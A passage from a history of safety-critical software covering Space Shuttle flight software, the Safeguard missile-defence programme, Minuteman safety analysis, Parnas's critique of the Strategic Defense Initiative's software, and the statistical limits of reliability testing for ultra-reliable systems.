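Tomayko gives several reasons for the split. Software weighs nothing, so engineers use it to solve problems that would otherwise need extra equipment, and this had made it the component that connected all the others. NASA wanted the people responsible for it to answer to NASA. It also expected the software to keep changing long after the vehicle's design had settled, and the people who wrote it would be best able to maintain it. When NASA moved Shuttle operations from Rockwell to Lockheed in 1983, the software stayed with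 the same contractor. Distance had also caused delays on Apollo, when new ideas sometimes took three or four weeks to travel between Houston and MIT, whereas IBM already had a building and several hundred people near the space centre.

Neither contractor could have done the work alone. IBM had little experience of flight control, and Rockwell had never developed software on this scale. NASA's own engineers wrote the first two levels of requirements. Garman wrote the top level, which described the whole system, and the second level specified which functions ran when and with what data. Rockwell turned these into detailed requirements for each module, and every item had to be traceable to the level above. NASA wanted a few people to determine the design and everyone else to implement it.

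The arrangement also caused friction. IBM's engineers thought Rockwell told them too much about how to write the program, and some suspected it did so out of pique. Rockwell spent two years arguing that the operating system should give each task a fixed slot in a repeating cycle. IBM, at NASA's urging, wanted the most urgent task to interrupt the others, as on Apollo, because such a system degrades gradually when overloaded. IBM's approach was adopted in 1975.

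NASA's choice of programming language was another response to Apollo. Richard Parten, the first head of Johnson's software division, wanted to use HAL/S, a new high-level language that made programs much easier to change. Many managers objected that it would produce slow code. Parten had IBM's best low-level programmers write a set of test programs, then timed them against the same functions written in HAL/S. The difference was small enough, at 10 to 15 per cent, to end the argument.

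NASA was less successful at predicting the software's size. Early studies put it at around 28,000 words, and Rockwell won its contract partly on an estimate of 32,000. Because earlier programs had outgrown their computers, NASA doubled that figure and bought 64,000 words of memory for each machine. The software eventually exceeded 700,000 words. The crew could load the program for each phase of flight from tape, so not all of it had to be in memory at once, but the ascent program alone was 140,000 words at first. NASA headquarters demanded that it be cut to 80,000. IBM reduced it to 98,840 by moving functions into later phases, and NASA also had to enlarge the memory.

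Between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, NASA and its contractors made more than 2,000 changes to the requirements for the Shuttle software. The software cost about $200 million, against an initial estimate of $20 million. This is hard to reconcile with IBM's own account at the time. Mills (1980), in *The management of software engineering*, reported that IBM's Federal Systems Division had managed some 7,000 person-years of NASA software work in ten years with "few late or overrun deliveries". The most likely explanation is that IBM measured each delivery against the requirements in force at the time. Every approved change would have brought a new budget and date, so deliveries could be on time and within budget even as the total cost rose to ten times the first estimate.

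### IBM's checkers and NASA's control board

IBM managed verification separately from development, and the two groups shared no managers or staff below its overall Shuttle manager. The verification group had slightly less than half as many people as the development group and spent 35 per cent of the software budget. Verification was not fully independent, because both groups worked for IBM, but the separation gave the verifiers no reason to protect the programmers.

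The checkers began planning their tests before the requirements were finished. They treated the software they received as untested, although the developers had already reviewed and tested every module. For each test, they wrote down the exact inputs and outputs to expect, including what the astronauts' screens should show. They could also argue that a requirement was wrong. The software for the first flight had to pass 1,020 of these tests.

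Reading the code was as productive as running it. Programmers and their colleagues inspected each module for logic errors, and then the verification group did the same. These inspections produced more than half of all discrepancy reports (records of a failure to meet the specification), a proportion similar to Apollo's.

Once IBM delivered a version, NASA took over configuration control. Anyone could propose a change, including astronauts, trainers and programmers, and in 1981 about 20 proposals arrived each week. In 1983 IBM still had 30 to 40 people who did nothing but analyse them. A NASA board decided which changes to approve. Its first chairman was Howard Tindall, who had managed the Apollo software and now ran the directorate responsible for data systems. Chairing the board conflicted with running the directorate, so NASA moved the board to the office in charge of the Shuttle program.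 An approved requirement took two years on average to reach the spacecraft. The process was slow, but without it, reasonable changes could have interacted in ways that nobody had examined.

NASA owned the facilities where this work happened. At Johnson Space Center it built a software factory, later called the Software Production Facility, with mainframes, simulators and three real Shuttle computers. In the mid-1970s IBM had as many people writing tools for the factory as writing flight software, and the tools grew to more than a million lines of code. Astronauts and engineers then ran each version of the flight software for about six months in NASA's avionics laboratory and in the training and flight simulators. These runs found faults that the planned tests had missed, although they were not formally part of verification.

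The tools could introduce faults of their own. A few days before the seventh shuttle flight, in June 1983, an IBM employee found an error in the latest version of the compiler, the program that translates HAL/S into machine code. Before the launch, IBM and NASA had to check every one of the more than 200 flight modules compiled with that version.

The Shuttle group is best known for how it dealt with errors. After correcting the code, the team traced the cause, changed whatever step of the process had let someone make the mistake and others overlook it, and searched the rest of the software for similar faults. Managers blamed the process for mistakes, not the person, and no single person was responsible for writing or checking any piece of code. Most people worked from eight to five, and many stayed for decades. In the interview *Shuttle primary computer system*, the software's developers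 explain that schedule pressure tempts programmers to write fast and fix later, and that careful design costs less in the end.

Neither NASA nor IBM believed that this had made the software complete or correct. Tomayko reports that both knew they could never fully certify it, because inputs could arrive in too many combinations and at too many times. NASA could waive a fault that was found late or would be expensive to fix, as long as it did not immediately endanger the crew, and write a note for the astronauts. "We are dependent on smart pilots," Parten said. By the seventh flight, these notes and descriptions ran to more than 200 pages.

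### The backup program and the first launch attempt

Four of the Shuttle's five computers ran identical software during launch and landing. NASA had wanted five in this group, so that a mission could continue after one failure and land safely after a second, but it settled for four to save money. In theory, four computers were still much safer than three. Studies of aircraft with similar systems predicted that computer failures would destroy an aircraft three times in a million flights with three computers, and four times in a billion flights with four.

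The four computers had to work more closely in step than any computers had before. Whenever one read data, sent a command or moved to a new module, it signalled to the others and waited up to four milliseconds for their signals. The computers also compared summaries of their latest outputs about six times a second. If one computer's summary differed from the others' three times in a row, the others stopped using its signals and warned the crew. The hydraulic devices that moved the control surfaces received commands from all four computers, so three working computers could physically overpower a faulty one. NASA first tried the scheme on an F-8 fighter, which kept flying safely when individual computers failed. In the Shuttle's first free-flight landing test, in 1977, a computer failed just as the carrier aircraft released the vehicle, and the crew landed normally.

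The scheme protected against computers that broke but not against a mistake in the program, which all four shared. NASA therefore kept the fifth computer and had Rockwell write a second, much simpler program for it, under a different NASA directorate from the one that supervised IBM. This Backup Flight System could take the Shuttle into orbit, handle some aborts and return it to Earth. If the main software failed, a pilot could switch to the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller.

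Garman thought NASA had "probably" done more harm than good by adding the backup program. He argued that once the primary programmers knew about it, they no longer felt that the crew's survival depended on them alone. He also argued that fitting two unlike programs together had forced compromises on the primary one. The effect on the programmers is difficult to test, but the launch attempt on 10 April 1981 bore out his objection about compromises.

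Garman's account of that day, which the NASA Office of Logic Design later excerpted, begins about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, when the crew and technicians tried to start the backup and could not. The backup had to be ready to take over at once, so it read the sensor data that the primary computers collected. Rockwell had built the backup around a fixed timetable, as the company had wanted all along, and each piece of data was due in its own slot. The primary software did not naturally keep a regular timetable, so IBM had modified it to keep one for the backup. When data came at the wrong time, the backup treated this as a sign of trouble in the primary computers and stopped reading from that source.

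The fault was in how the primary software set its clock. When the first primary computer started up, its operating system calculated the start of the timetable from a queue of timed events, a method that relied on nothing in the queue distorting the result. About two years before the launch, a programmer had added a routine that put a delay into that queue. It did no harm until about a year later, when another change made the delay slightly longer. From then on, each time the first computer started, there was a 1 in 67 chance that some of the primary software would run one cycle out of step with the rest, as it did this time. The other three primary computers took their timing from the first, so all four agreed and only the backup detected the error.

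NASA called off the launch. Once engineers understood the problem, they restarted the primary computers to fix it and confirmed that the timing was right. Columbia flew two days later.

Neither change looked dangerous by itself, and ordinary testing was unlikely to expose the fault they caused together. The fault could appear only at start-up, and a tester who had started the system from scratch 46 times would still have had an even chance of never seeing it. Benington had warned of such changes in 1956. The incident revealed a real fault in the primary software, but that fault mattered only because there was a backup, so the incident does not settle whether the backup was worth having.

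Flight experience does not settle the matter either. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) noted that no crew had ever switched to the backup, and none had by the time the Shuttle retired in 2011. The backup may have been unnecessary, or the occasion for it may not have arisen. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) pointed out that the primary and backup programs used the same requirements and algorithms. The backup could therefore protect only against coding errors, and perhaps not all of those, since experiments had found that programmers working separately often make the same mistakes.

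### What the error counts left out

The Shuttle software acquired a reputation for having no defects. The most cited figures come from the journalist Charles Fishman, who in 1996 profiled the group that wrote it. By then the group was part of Lockheed Martin and had about 260 people and a budget of about $35 million a year. Fishman reported one error in each of the last three releases, each about 420,000 lines of code, and 17 errors in the last eleven releases combined. These counts are remarkably low for a program of that size, but they include only the errors that someone had found.

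Some software errors reached space. In May 1992, while Endeavour's crew was chasing a stranded communications satellite, a rendezvous calculation failed to produce an answer because of a tiny mismatch in numerical precision, and controllers in Houston had to work around it. Other errors nearly destroyed expensive NASA hardware, but none destroyed a Shuttle. The two fatal accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, began with a leaking booster seal and a piece of insulating foam, respectively.

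Leveson, who had compared software with steam boilers the year before, chaired the National Research Council's committee. The committee asked how the program's managers knew which parts of the software could kill the crew, and found that they had no systematic way of knowing. Two of NASA's centres confirmed in writing that nobody traced hazards in the vehicle to particular software requirements or modules.

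In 1979 the aerospace company TRW analysed the Shuttle software for NASA and identified 38 ways in which it might behave dangerously. The work stopped that year, perhaps because of budget cuts or because people thought it unnecessary once the software was finished. When the committee asked about the analysis 14 years later, the software developers did not seem to know that it existed. The only person involved who knew of it worked in NASA's headquarters safety office and had worked on the analysis at TRW. In the meantime, the developers usually judged how critical each change was more or less from scratch. Many of the safety reasons behind the original design existed only in engineers' memories, so a later programmer might undo a precaution without realising it was one.

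While looking through discrepancy reports for another purpose, the committee found three that had started in the most severe category and never reached the control board. In one, the software could separate the solid rocket boosters too early. The contractor and a NASA manager agreed that the problem was real but decided that an existing entry in the list of accepted hazards covered it. They did not tell the people who kept that list that software was a new possible cause of the same disaster. The second fault had no software solution, so the recommendation was to write a note for the crew. The third concerned a possible loss of power, which was ruled out after analysis.

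All three decisions may have been right. But a single manager had approved them outside the process that NASA's confidence depended on, and the committee could not tell how many similar cases existed. In each case the manager's office had also lowered the rating to a category meaning there was no discrepancy. An error count based on such reports would presumably have left out all three.

The committee found that NASA's safety staff had little capacity to intervene. Of the nearly 400 people working on safety, reliability and quality at Johnson, 16 dealt with flight software, and only one of the civil servants among those 16 was assigned to its safety. A draft guideline on software safety had gone four years without approval because NASA required every centre to agree. The headquarters safety office could only advise the centres.

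NASA and IBM were exceptionally good at controlling changes and at step 7 of the eight-step engineering process, checking the software against its requirements. They were much weaker at steps 3 to 5, which deal with hazards. The committee considered this the more dangerous weakness, because most accidents involving software had come from programs that correctly carried out an unsafe requirement. Outside reviewers also found that the inspections focused on normal operation and paid too little attention to abnormal conditions, such as equipment failing at a bad time, where requirements are most likely to be incomplete.

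NASA found its close supervision the easiest part of the Shuttle approach to give up, and it later left much more to the contractor with Boeing's Starliner capsule. The Shuttle was also protected because its orbital functions were not fully automatic. When the software misbehaved in orbit, astronauts or Mission Control could usually take over and finish the job by hand. No process document describes this protection.

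## The Safeguard missile-defence software and the dispute over its successor, 1967–1988

Safeguard, the missile-defence system that Bell Laboratories developed for the US Army, left people much less time to step in than the Shuttle did. It was meant to destroy Soviet nuclear warheads in flight with nuclear-armed interceptors. A long-range radar in North Dakota would detect incoming missiles and predict their paths. A second radar, at the missile site, would track them and guide two kinds of interceptor: Spartan, which worked above the atmosphere, and Sprint, which worked inside it. *Ballistic Missile Defense*, by Davis and Couch, estimates that a defence that waits for warheads to re-enter the atmosphere has around 30 seconds to detect, track and destroy them. Officers decided whether to release the weapons, but the computers did most of the other work, including sending new orders to the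 radars every few milliseconds.

Bell had worked on missile defence since 1957. In 1967 it began to design a system for deployment, called Sentinel, which was meant to protect American cities. In 1969 the government kept the same equipment but renamed the system Safeguard and changed its goal to protecting the silos of Minuteman, the Air Force's land-based nuclear missile.

*SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) reports 735,000 instructions of real-time software, which ran the defence and its exercises. It lists another 580,000 statements for compilers, simulators and other tools, and 830,000 instructions for installing and maintaining the radars and computers. The total is about 2.1 million, although statements and instructions are not quite the same unit, and it excludes several hundred thousand instructions for test drivers and special simulations. As in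 SAGE, most of the code was used to build, test and maintain the operational system. The work took 90 months, from the first Sentinel requirements to full system integration.

### One contractor and one customer

At SAGE, no firm had authority over the others. Safeguard's prime contractor, Western Electric, gave its sister company Bell Laboratories responsibility for essentially all the research and development. Bell's managers could therefore make major decisions quickly and direct the makers of the radars, missiles and computers. The Army had a single programme manager, whose office negotiated changes to the system with one department at Bell. *Management and Overall Approach*, Bell Laboratories' review of the project's lessons, says this protected designers from a stream of "what if" studies. It also says Bell probably could not have met its schedules if several companies had shared the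 responsibility.

Their best evidence comes from the parts of the project that Bell did not fully control. A separate Army agency directed the communications links, and Bell lacked full authority over the power and cooling equipment. Both caused significant problems. The communications agency tended to keep its suppliers away from Bell's designers, probably to limit changes, and monthly meetings did not make up for the lack of contact between engineers. This comparison within one project is useful, but the people making it would have received the extra authority.

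Within Bell itself, one department wrote the requirements and another evaluated them, but nobody was responsible for coordinating their implementation. Incompatibilities between subsystems were discovered late, and individual project managers had to fix them.

IBM wrote much of the software. Bell split the work into small, well-defined tasks rather than handing over a specification and waiting for the result. A Bell engineer, usually a first-line supervisor, monitored each task and dealt directly with a counterpart at the supplier.

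### Paying for software that nobody could specify in advance

Military customers often used cost-plus contracts, as on Linesman, of two common kinds. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract sets the profit at the start, so the supplier earns the same for excellent work as for mediocre. A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract sets the profit by a formula, for instance more if a radar reaches a certain power by a certain date and less if it is late. Incentive fees worked well on many parts of Safeguard, but Bell's managers thought they were a poor fit for complex software.

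A formula needs a target that both sides can state at the start and measure at the end. Nobody could state the software requirements precisely until the system design was complete, and they kept changing after that. A major change would reopen the contract, and a supplier that knew it was in trouble could use the negotiation to recover its position. The things that were easy to count, such as routines written or faults corrected, were also poor measures of progress, because a count treats a trivial routine the same as a critical one.

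In January 1969 Bell signed a cost-plus-award-fee contract instead. NASA and the Navy had used this form, but the military's procurement regulations did not yet recognise it. MacWilliams and Petersen explain how it worked in a special journal issue on the project, the Bell System Technical Journal's *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (1975):

1. Each month, the Bell engineer monitoring a task scored the supplier from 59 (a failure) to 100. The categories were planning, conformance to requirements, cooperation, and the quality and quantity of technical work. The engineer also wrote down the reasons.
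2. Bell's project managers reviewed these scores and added their own for the supplier's management. The supplier received the results early in the following month, and the two sides discussed them face to face.
3. Every three months a board of Bell managers reviewed the scores and could adjust them.
4. Bell's local director of purchasing then set the fee. The supplier could discuss the decision but not appeal against it.

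The fee rose roughly linearly with the score, from the base fee at 59 to a maximum of 15 per cent at 100. With no base fee, a score of 80 would earn 15 × (80 − 59) ÷ (100 − 59), or about 7.7 per cent. Bell intended a score of 80 to earn about as much as good work would under a fixed fee.

The contract involved up to about 800 people and, by October 1974, over $130 million of work. It also took up a lot of the customer's time. In July 1971, 44 task monitors and 17 project managers at Bell were rating the supplier's work alongside their other duties.

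Some of the supplier's managers complained that the scores were arbitrary, and some tried to please the monitors instead of using their own judgement about how to do the job. MacWilliams and Petersen report that these problems mostly disappeared once senior managers reviewed the ratings. They also argue that if a proper evaluation leads to a high fee, the customer is by definition getting the product it wants. That is true only if the monitors could recognise good software. Bell did not run a comparable part of the software under another kind of contract, so nobody can say how much the award fee contributed to the result. Its most plausible benefit was that someone who understood each task had to look at it closely every month and write down what was wrong.

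### Requirements written in a hurry

The award fee let work begin before the requirements were firm, but programmers still needed requirements. A department of about thirty engineers and programmers wrote them. In July 1969, three months after the government redirected the project, the department published a first issue with many of the numbers still missing. Bell and the Army took until May 1972 to agree on a version for formal control. Bell's managers later concluded that the project had devoted too few of its resources, about 7 per cent, to writing requirements.

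Donald Meseke, who helped to write them, gives an example of the problems this caused. The original plan called for each section to list the inputs and outputs of the function it described, but the department ran out of time and left the lists out. One function had to stop an action that another had started. The document only implied the signal for this, and the software designers missed it. Testers discovered the omission while joining finished programs. The team then had to ask whether the action really needed to stop, and how much retesting a repair would involve.

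Meseke also noticed that engineers often found it easier to describe a technique than to say how well the function had to perform. If a requirement gives only the technique, a tester can check only that the program uses it, so a tracking program could pass every test and still lose the warhead.

Control of code changes developed gradually. At first programmers changed their own code freely. When they began to combine programs, they recorded each problem and its solution on a standard form, and later a central group logged the forms and issued the official versions. The departments resisted and kept their own control groups. The central group checked that the paperwork matched the code but did not make the changes. Daniel Van Haften, who worked on the system, thought the group should have made them, to ensure that all the approved changes and no others went in.

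For the same issue of the Bell System Technical Journal, Musa and Woomer interviewed 26 Safeguard software managers. They were surprised to find that the lack of a well-developed programming method had not been a serious problem, although the resulting experiments had taken time and money. The inexperience of many programmers had also mattered little. The managers generally agreed that choosing good people had mattered most, and they associated success in each area with clear and stable requirements. These are the opinions of people whose project had just been declared a success, but they fit the experience of SAGE, where a small experienced group directed many novices.

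Some of the same managers saw a basic difference between software and hardware. They believed that good tools and the constraints of physics would ensure a reasonable hardware product, but that good programming tools would not ensure a good program.

### Testing against an imagined attack

Bell's managers summarised their approach as plan, simulate, test, repeated three times over. Testing took most of the development time and money. It had five main parts, some of which overlapped:

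1. Simulation. Engineers modelled the whole system before the software existed, to find out whether a system that met its requirements would achieve its purpose. This led them to redesign how the software at both radars responded to overload.
2. Field experiments. On Meck Island, in the Pacific atoll of Kwajalein, Bell built a prototype of the missile-site radar with its computers and interceptors. Between 1969 and 1974 engineers ran three increasingly ambitious sets of software there against real missiles.
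3. The Madison test bed. In Madison, New Jersey, Bell installed the computers for both radars, together with parts of the radar and missile equipment. Programmers first tested small units of code on commercial computers. Separate teams then combined the units at Madison and ran them against simulated attacks.
4. Site acceptance. In North Dakota, the software ran with the complete radars and launch equipment. Formal tests ranged from tracking satellites to simulated attacks at the heaviest load in the design.
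5. The "Endpoint Test". The testers could not try every possible attack, so for each operating mode they defined one test at full load. They built up to it with lighter attacks, first simulating the other sites, then connecting sites in pairs, and finally connecting all of them.

To simulate an attack, Safeguard's computer could split into two independent machines, one running the battle software and the other simulating the enemy. The second machine read a prepared attack from tape and calculated the echoes the radar should receive, which special equipment then fed into the radar receiver. The battle software responded almost exactly as it would in war. Bell gave each radar site its own exerciser because regular practice was the only way to discover whether a system that might never be used in war was deteriorating.

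The engineers found that the exerciser could not keep up with the heaviest traffic. More hardware would have been expensive, so they modified the battle software instead, which slightly reduced its performance. This was arguably sensible, since they would have had to trust any capacity they had not tested.

The field experiments provided the best evidence because the missiles and the physics of re-entry were real. They showed, for example, how a missile's tanks broke up, information that Bell's managers considered vital to the project. These were controlled experiments rather than rehearsals for war, and the managers thought that trials against the expected attack alone would never have produced the data they needed.

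The Endpoint Test was weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a war, because its attack was only as realistic as Bell's knowledge of Soviet missiles, which was incomplete. From 1967 to 1972, Bell repeatedly asked for measurements of Soviet test flights at the frequencies its radars used. The data for the long-range radar remained scarce and incomplete, and Bell never received any for the missile-site radar. Engineers had to extrapolate from other frequencies, using methods that the managers called questionable, and could not always check the resulting simulations against reality. SAGE's Desk Top III exercise had the same weakness, though Safeguard's builders were more open about it.

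The long-range radar had no prototype, and its developers did not clearly see the problems in its software requirements until the final phase of the work. Bell Laboratories concluded that nobody should undertake a large project without the time and money to build and thoroughly test a complete prototype. Benington had reached much the same conclusion about SAGE.

### How far Bell's claim of success holds

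According to Bell's managers, perhaps the most important lesson was that a company could develop a large weapon system on schedule, to specification and at a controlled cost. They had an interest in saying so, because opponents of Safeguard had argued that nobody could build it successfully. The managers admitted that the cost was hard to judge because of inflation, changes of plan and the lack of an initial cost target.

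The government had also made the job much smaller. *SAFEGUARD System* set out the original plan for up to twelve sites. After the arms treaty of 1972 and a decision by Congress, only the North Dakota complex and a command centre in Colorado remained. The first site needed nearly all of the software whether or not others followed, so the cut weakens the claim less than the drop in sites suggests. But Bell never had to coordinate a dozen sites or maintain different versions of the software for them.

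Davis and Couch give a less flattering account. Davis worked on missile-defence technology for the Army, and Couch had written software for Safeguard. They praise the computer, which ran for nearly ten years without a significant hardware failure. But its software was complex and hard to change without breaking something. If a processor failed, the hardware could switch in a spare within a second, but the recovery procedure stopped all the battle software, which then took 10 to 20 seconds to restart. That could use up a third to two-thirds of the time available for an interception inside the atmosphere. The design also had no means of containing software faults. Apollo's much smaller computer, by contrast, could restart in the middle of a landing and resume its vital jobs almost at once.

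*Data Processing System* describes an electromechanical switch in each missile's launch cell that protected against accidental launch without relying on the battle software. The switch interrupted the firing circuits until a coded message from the command centre closed it. This guard could prevent an unwanted launch but could not help a necessary one succeed. A government committee on nuclear weapon safety reviewed the equipment and required a new design after Bell had already released the old one for manufacture. Bell's managers complained that the reviewers had not written down their criteria in advance.

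Safeguard became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted to close it the next day, and the Army shut down the missile site early in 1976. The project showed that a well-run organisation could deliver a huge real-time program that met its specification. Safeguard never faced an attack, so its time in service did not show whether the specification described the right system.

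### Minuteman and the search for one kind of failure

The Air Force had a narrower worry about the Minuteman missiles that Safeguard protected. A mistake or malicious change in their software might contribute to an unauthorised launch or detonation. The Minuteman programme therefore developed a second model of independent checking, which the Air Force called nuclear safety cross-check analysis.

Under this method, an organisation independent of the developer examines the software solely for nuclear safety. Its analysts first list what the software must never do. They break the program into its smallest functions and rate each one high, medium, low or none for its influence on any event that could lead to a launch or detonation. For the functions that matter most, they choose the analyses and tests and write down the expected results before running them. They also protect the code, their tools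 and their own results against tampering, because a dishonest programmer is one of the hazards.

Safeguard's testers were separate from its programmers, but everyone was trying to get the same system working by the same date. The Minuteman checkers had no such goal. Their method also began with hazards and traced them to particular parts of the program, which NASA later failed to do for the Shuttle. But the analysis supported only a very limited conclusion. A program could pass and still send the missile to the wrong place, because the checkers did not examine whether it would hit its target.

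This approach only partly suited missile defence. A short list of forbidden actions covers accidental launches, but a system that avoided them all could still let every warhead through.

### Parnas's case against the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was to use sensors and weapons in space and on the ground to attack missiles from launch onwards. One common estimate was that the software would run to about ten million lines, more than ten times the size of Safeguard's real-time programs.

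David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on military aircraft software and would later help check reactor software, joined SDI's advisory panel on computing in 1985. He resigned that June, soon after its first meeting, and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust SDI's software, though he did not object to military work as such.

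Parnas argued that large programs become reliable through use, because programmers cannot foresee everything and tests reveal only some of their mistakes. People run the programs under real conditions, discover failures and correct them. He thought SDI's software could not be corrected this way, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over in perhaps 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for anyone to find and fix a fault.

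The programmers would also have to make assumptions about the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union would try to keep secret and could change. The computers would have to communicate through a network that the enemy was destroying and meet strict deadlines under a load that nobody could predict.

He then considered the proposed remedies. Better programming methods would help, but they would not replace experience of using the system in real conditions. Formal verification and automatic programming both require a precise statement of what the program should do, and none existed. Formal verification had the further problem that no one could prove a program of nearly this size correct. The artificial intelligence of the day relied on rules of thumb found by trial and error, which made programs less predictable.

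Supporters of SDI replied that the system did not have to be perfect, since even a defence that missed some missiles would complicate an attack. Parnas agreed that software with errors can be useful, but argued that nobody could tell a program with tolerable errors from one with a disastrous error. He also thought that an untrusted defence would be worse than none, because the United States, unable to rely on it, would have to keep its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would build more in case it worked.

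Herbert Lin, then at MIT, made a similar case in *Scientific American* in December 1985 about a comprehensive missile defence, which would have to work the first time anyone used it in earnest. For comparison, he reported that Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships, had missed six of 16 targets in an early operational test because of faulty software. The Navy could correct those faults and try again. Lin also stressed that the specification itself could be wrong if its writers did not anticipate what the enemy would do.

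Safeguard is good evidence that engineers could produce a missile-defence program of this general kind, but it does not refute Parnas's argument, which was about whether such a program could be trusted. Safeguard's builders had relied on simulated attacks for the same reason he gave. They also had an easier job, because Safeguard protected missile silos and could serve its purpose even if some warheads got through, while a defence of cities would have to stop nearly all of them.

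### The Eastport reply and the congressional assessment

The panel that Parnas had left, now called the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. It concluded that the software was feasible, but it also accepted some of the criticism. SDI's contractors were designing the sensors and weapons before the software, and the group thought the resulting system might be impossible to build or test. It wanted the needs of the software to shape the whole design.

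The panel mainly proposed decentralising the system. One tightly coordinated network would require an enormous program whose parts all depended on each other. If each group of weapons could operate largely on its own, its program would be smaller, engineers could test it separately, and one failure would not disable the rest. Two groups would sometimes shoot at the same target, but the panel thought testable software was worth a few wasted shots.

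Parnas answered that this helped less than it seemed to. Weapons that exchanged little information would be worse at distinguishing warheads from decoys, but if they exchanged a lot, they would again form one large system. If they all ran the same program, they would share its errors, so testers could not treat their failures as independent. And nobody could test even a single group under a real attack. The last objection applies to any architecture, while the first depends on how much information the sensors needed to share, a question of physics and design that neither side had settled.

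One supporter, Solomon Buchsbaum, was a senior executive at Bell Laboratories and had been on the editorial committee of the Bell System Technical Journal when it published the Safeguard papers. He told Congress that comparable systems on the ground had already demonstrated most of the essential features, and gave the telephone network as his main example. The network was large, distributed and reliable, but it had become so over decades of daily use in which nobody was trying to destroy it.

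Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in its 1988 report, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, that large software systems had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. A missile defence could track satellites and test launches in peacetime, but it could not be tried in the battle it was designed for. The office judged that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, and did not expect improvements in software engineering to change this much in the foreseeable future.

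David Weiss, who worked on the report, had written papers with Parnas, so the assessment was not wholly independent of Parnas's ideas. But while Parnas had said that nobody could ever trust the software, the office concluded more cautiously that the risk of disaster was large enough to take seriously, though it had no method for calculating that risk.

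## How much reliability testing can demonstrate: results of 1986–1993

The Office of Technology Assessment could not calculate how likely SDI's software was to fail in its first battle. Civil aviation does have a numerical target, and between 1986 and 1993 several researchers worked out how far testing could go toward showing that software meets it.

### One failure in a billion hours

US rules require any failure that would bring down an airliner to be "extremely improbable". In practice, engineers take this to mean no more than one failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which promotes aircraft safety, explains that this figure comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. The calculation assumes a round figure of 100 failure conditions that could each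 cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Numerical assessments of safety came into use partly because older methods were no longer always adequate. The FAA's guidance circular *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) explained that aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers could not always judge the effects of a failure from conventional analysis, tests and past data.

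The target is not extravagant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of suffering one such failure over 30 years of flying. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about ten accidents on average. They also noted that the target figure, as usually quoted, excludes software faults, and thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers treated every other risk numerically.

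### How long a test has to be

Software can have a failure rate even though a program is either right or wrong about a given input, because its inputs arrive more or less at random and a faulty program therefore fails at random times. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) showed that if every input has the same small chance of causing a failure, the time to the first failure closely follows an exponential distribution. The probability that a program with an average failure rate of r per hour runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−rT).

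Suppose engineers want to show that the rate is below r with confidence C, and the program passes a test of T hours without a failure. The test has to be long enough that a program with a rate of r would have had only a small chance, 1 − C, of passing:

e^(−rT) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the test:

**T = −ln(1 − C) / r**

Since −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 99 per cent confidence requires the program to run for about 4.6 billion hours, or some 525,000 years, without failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about 53 years. The 99 per cent means that a program with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour or worse would fail the test at least 99 times in 100. It is not the probability that the program meets the target.

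Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated an even longer time, 114 years on 10,000 copies. Their figure is the average wait for the first failure under a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

The formula is just as discouraging for an AI model as for an autopilot, and several of its assumptions make it optimistic. The most important is that each kind of input appears in testing about as often as it will in service. A billion hours of smooth cruising would be little evidence that an autopilot could land in a crosswind. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

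The software must also stay the same throughout the test. If the program fails and a programmer corrects it, the corrected program is a new one, and the correction may have introduced a worse fault, so the cautious response is to restart the test. Even if the engineers leave the program unchanged and accept one failure, the test for 99 per cent confidence grows from 4.6 to about 6.6 billion hours. Finally, testers must detect every failure, which requires knowing the right answer to every test. Butler and Finelli observed that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

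Testing does work for more modest targets. Some safety systems, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, act only when something else has gone wrong, so their targets are set in failures per demand. The same formula applies with demands in place of hours. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is feasible if a computer can simulate each one quickly. Tests of flight controls cannot be shortened this way, because the controls process ten or more inputs every second for the whole flight.

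### Finding and fixing faults

Programmers normally test a program, correct what fails and test again. Statisticians had developed reliability growth models to predict how dependable the program would be after the latest correction, so its improvement might serve as evidence of reliability without centuries of running the finished program.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the data of an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six faults. From this trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the airliner standard, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Both estimates assume that the trend continues unchanged far beyond the observed range.

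Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and removing it makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with a military command system. By the 40th failure, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, the estimate had grown, but total test time was 70 times as long. Another researcher had found that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

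### Even odds

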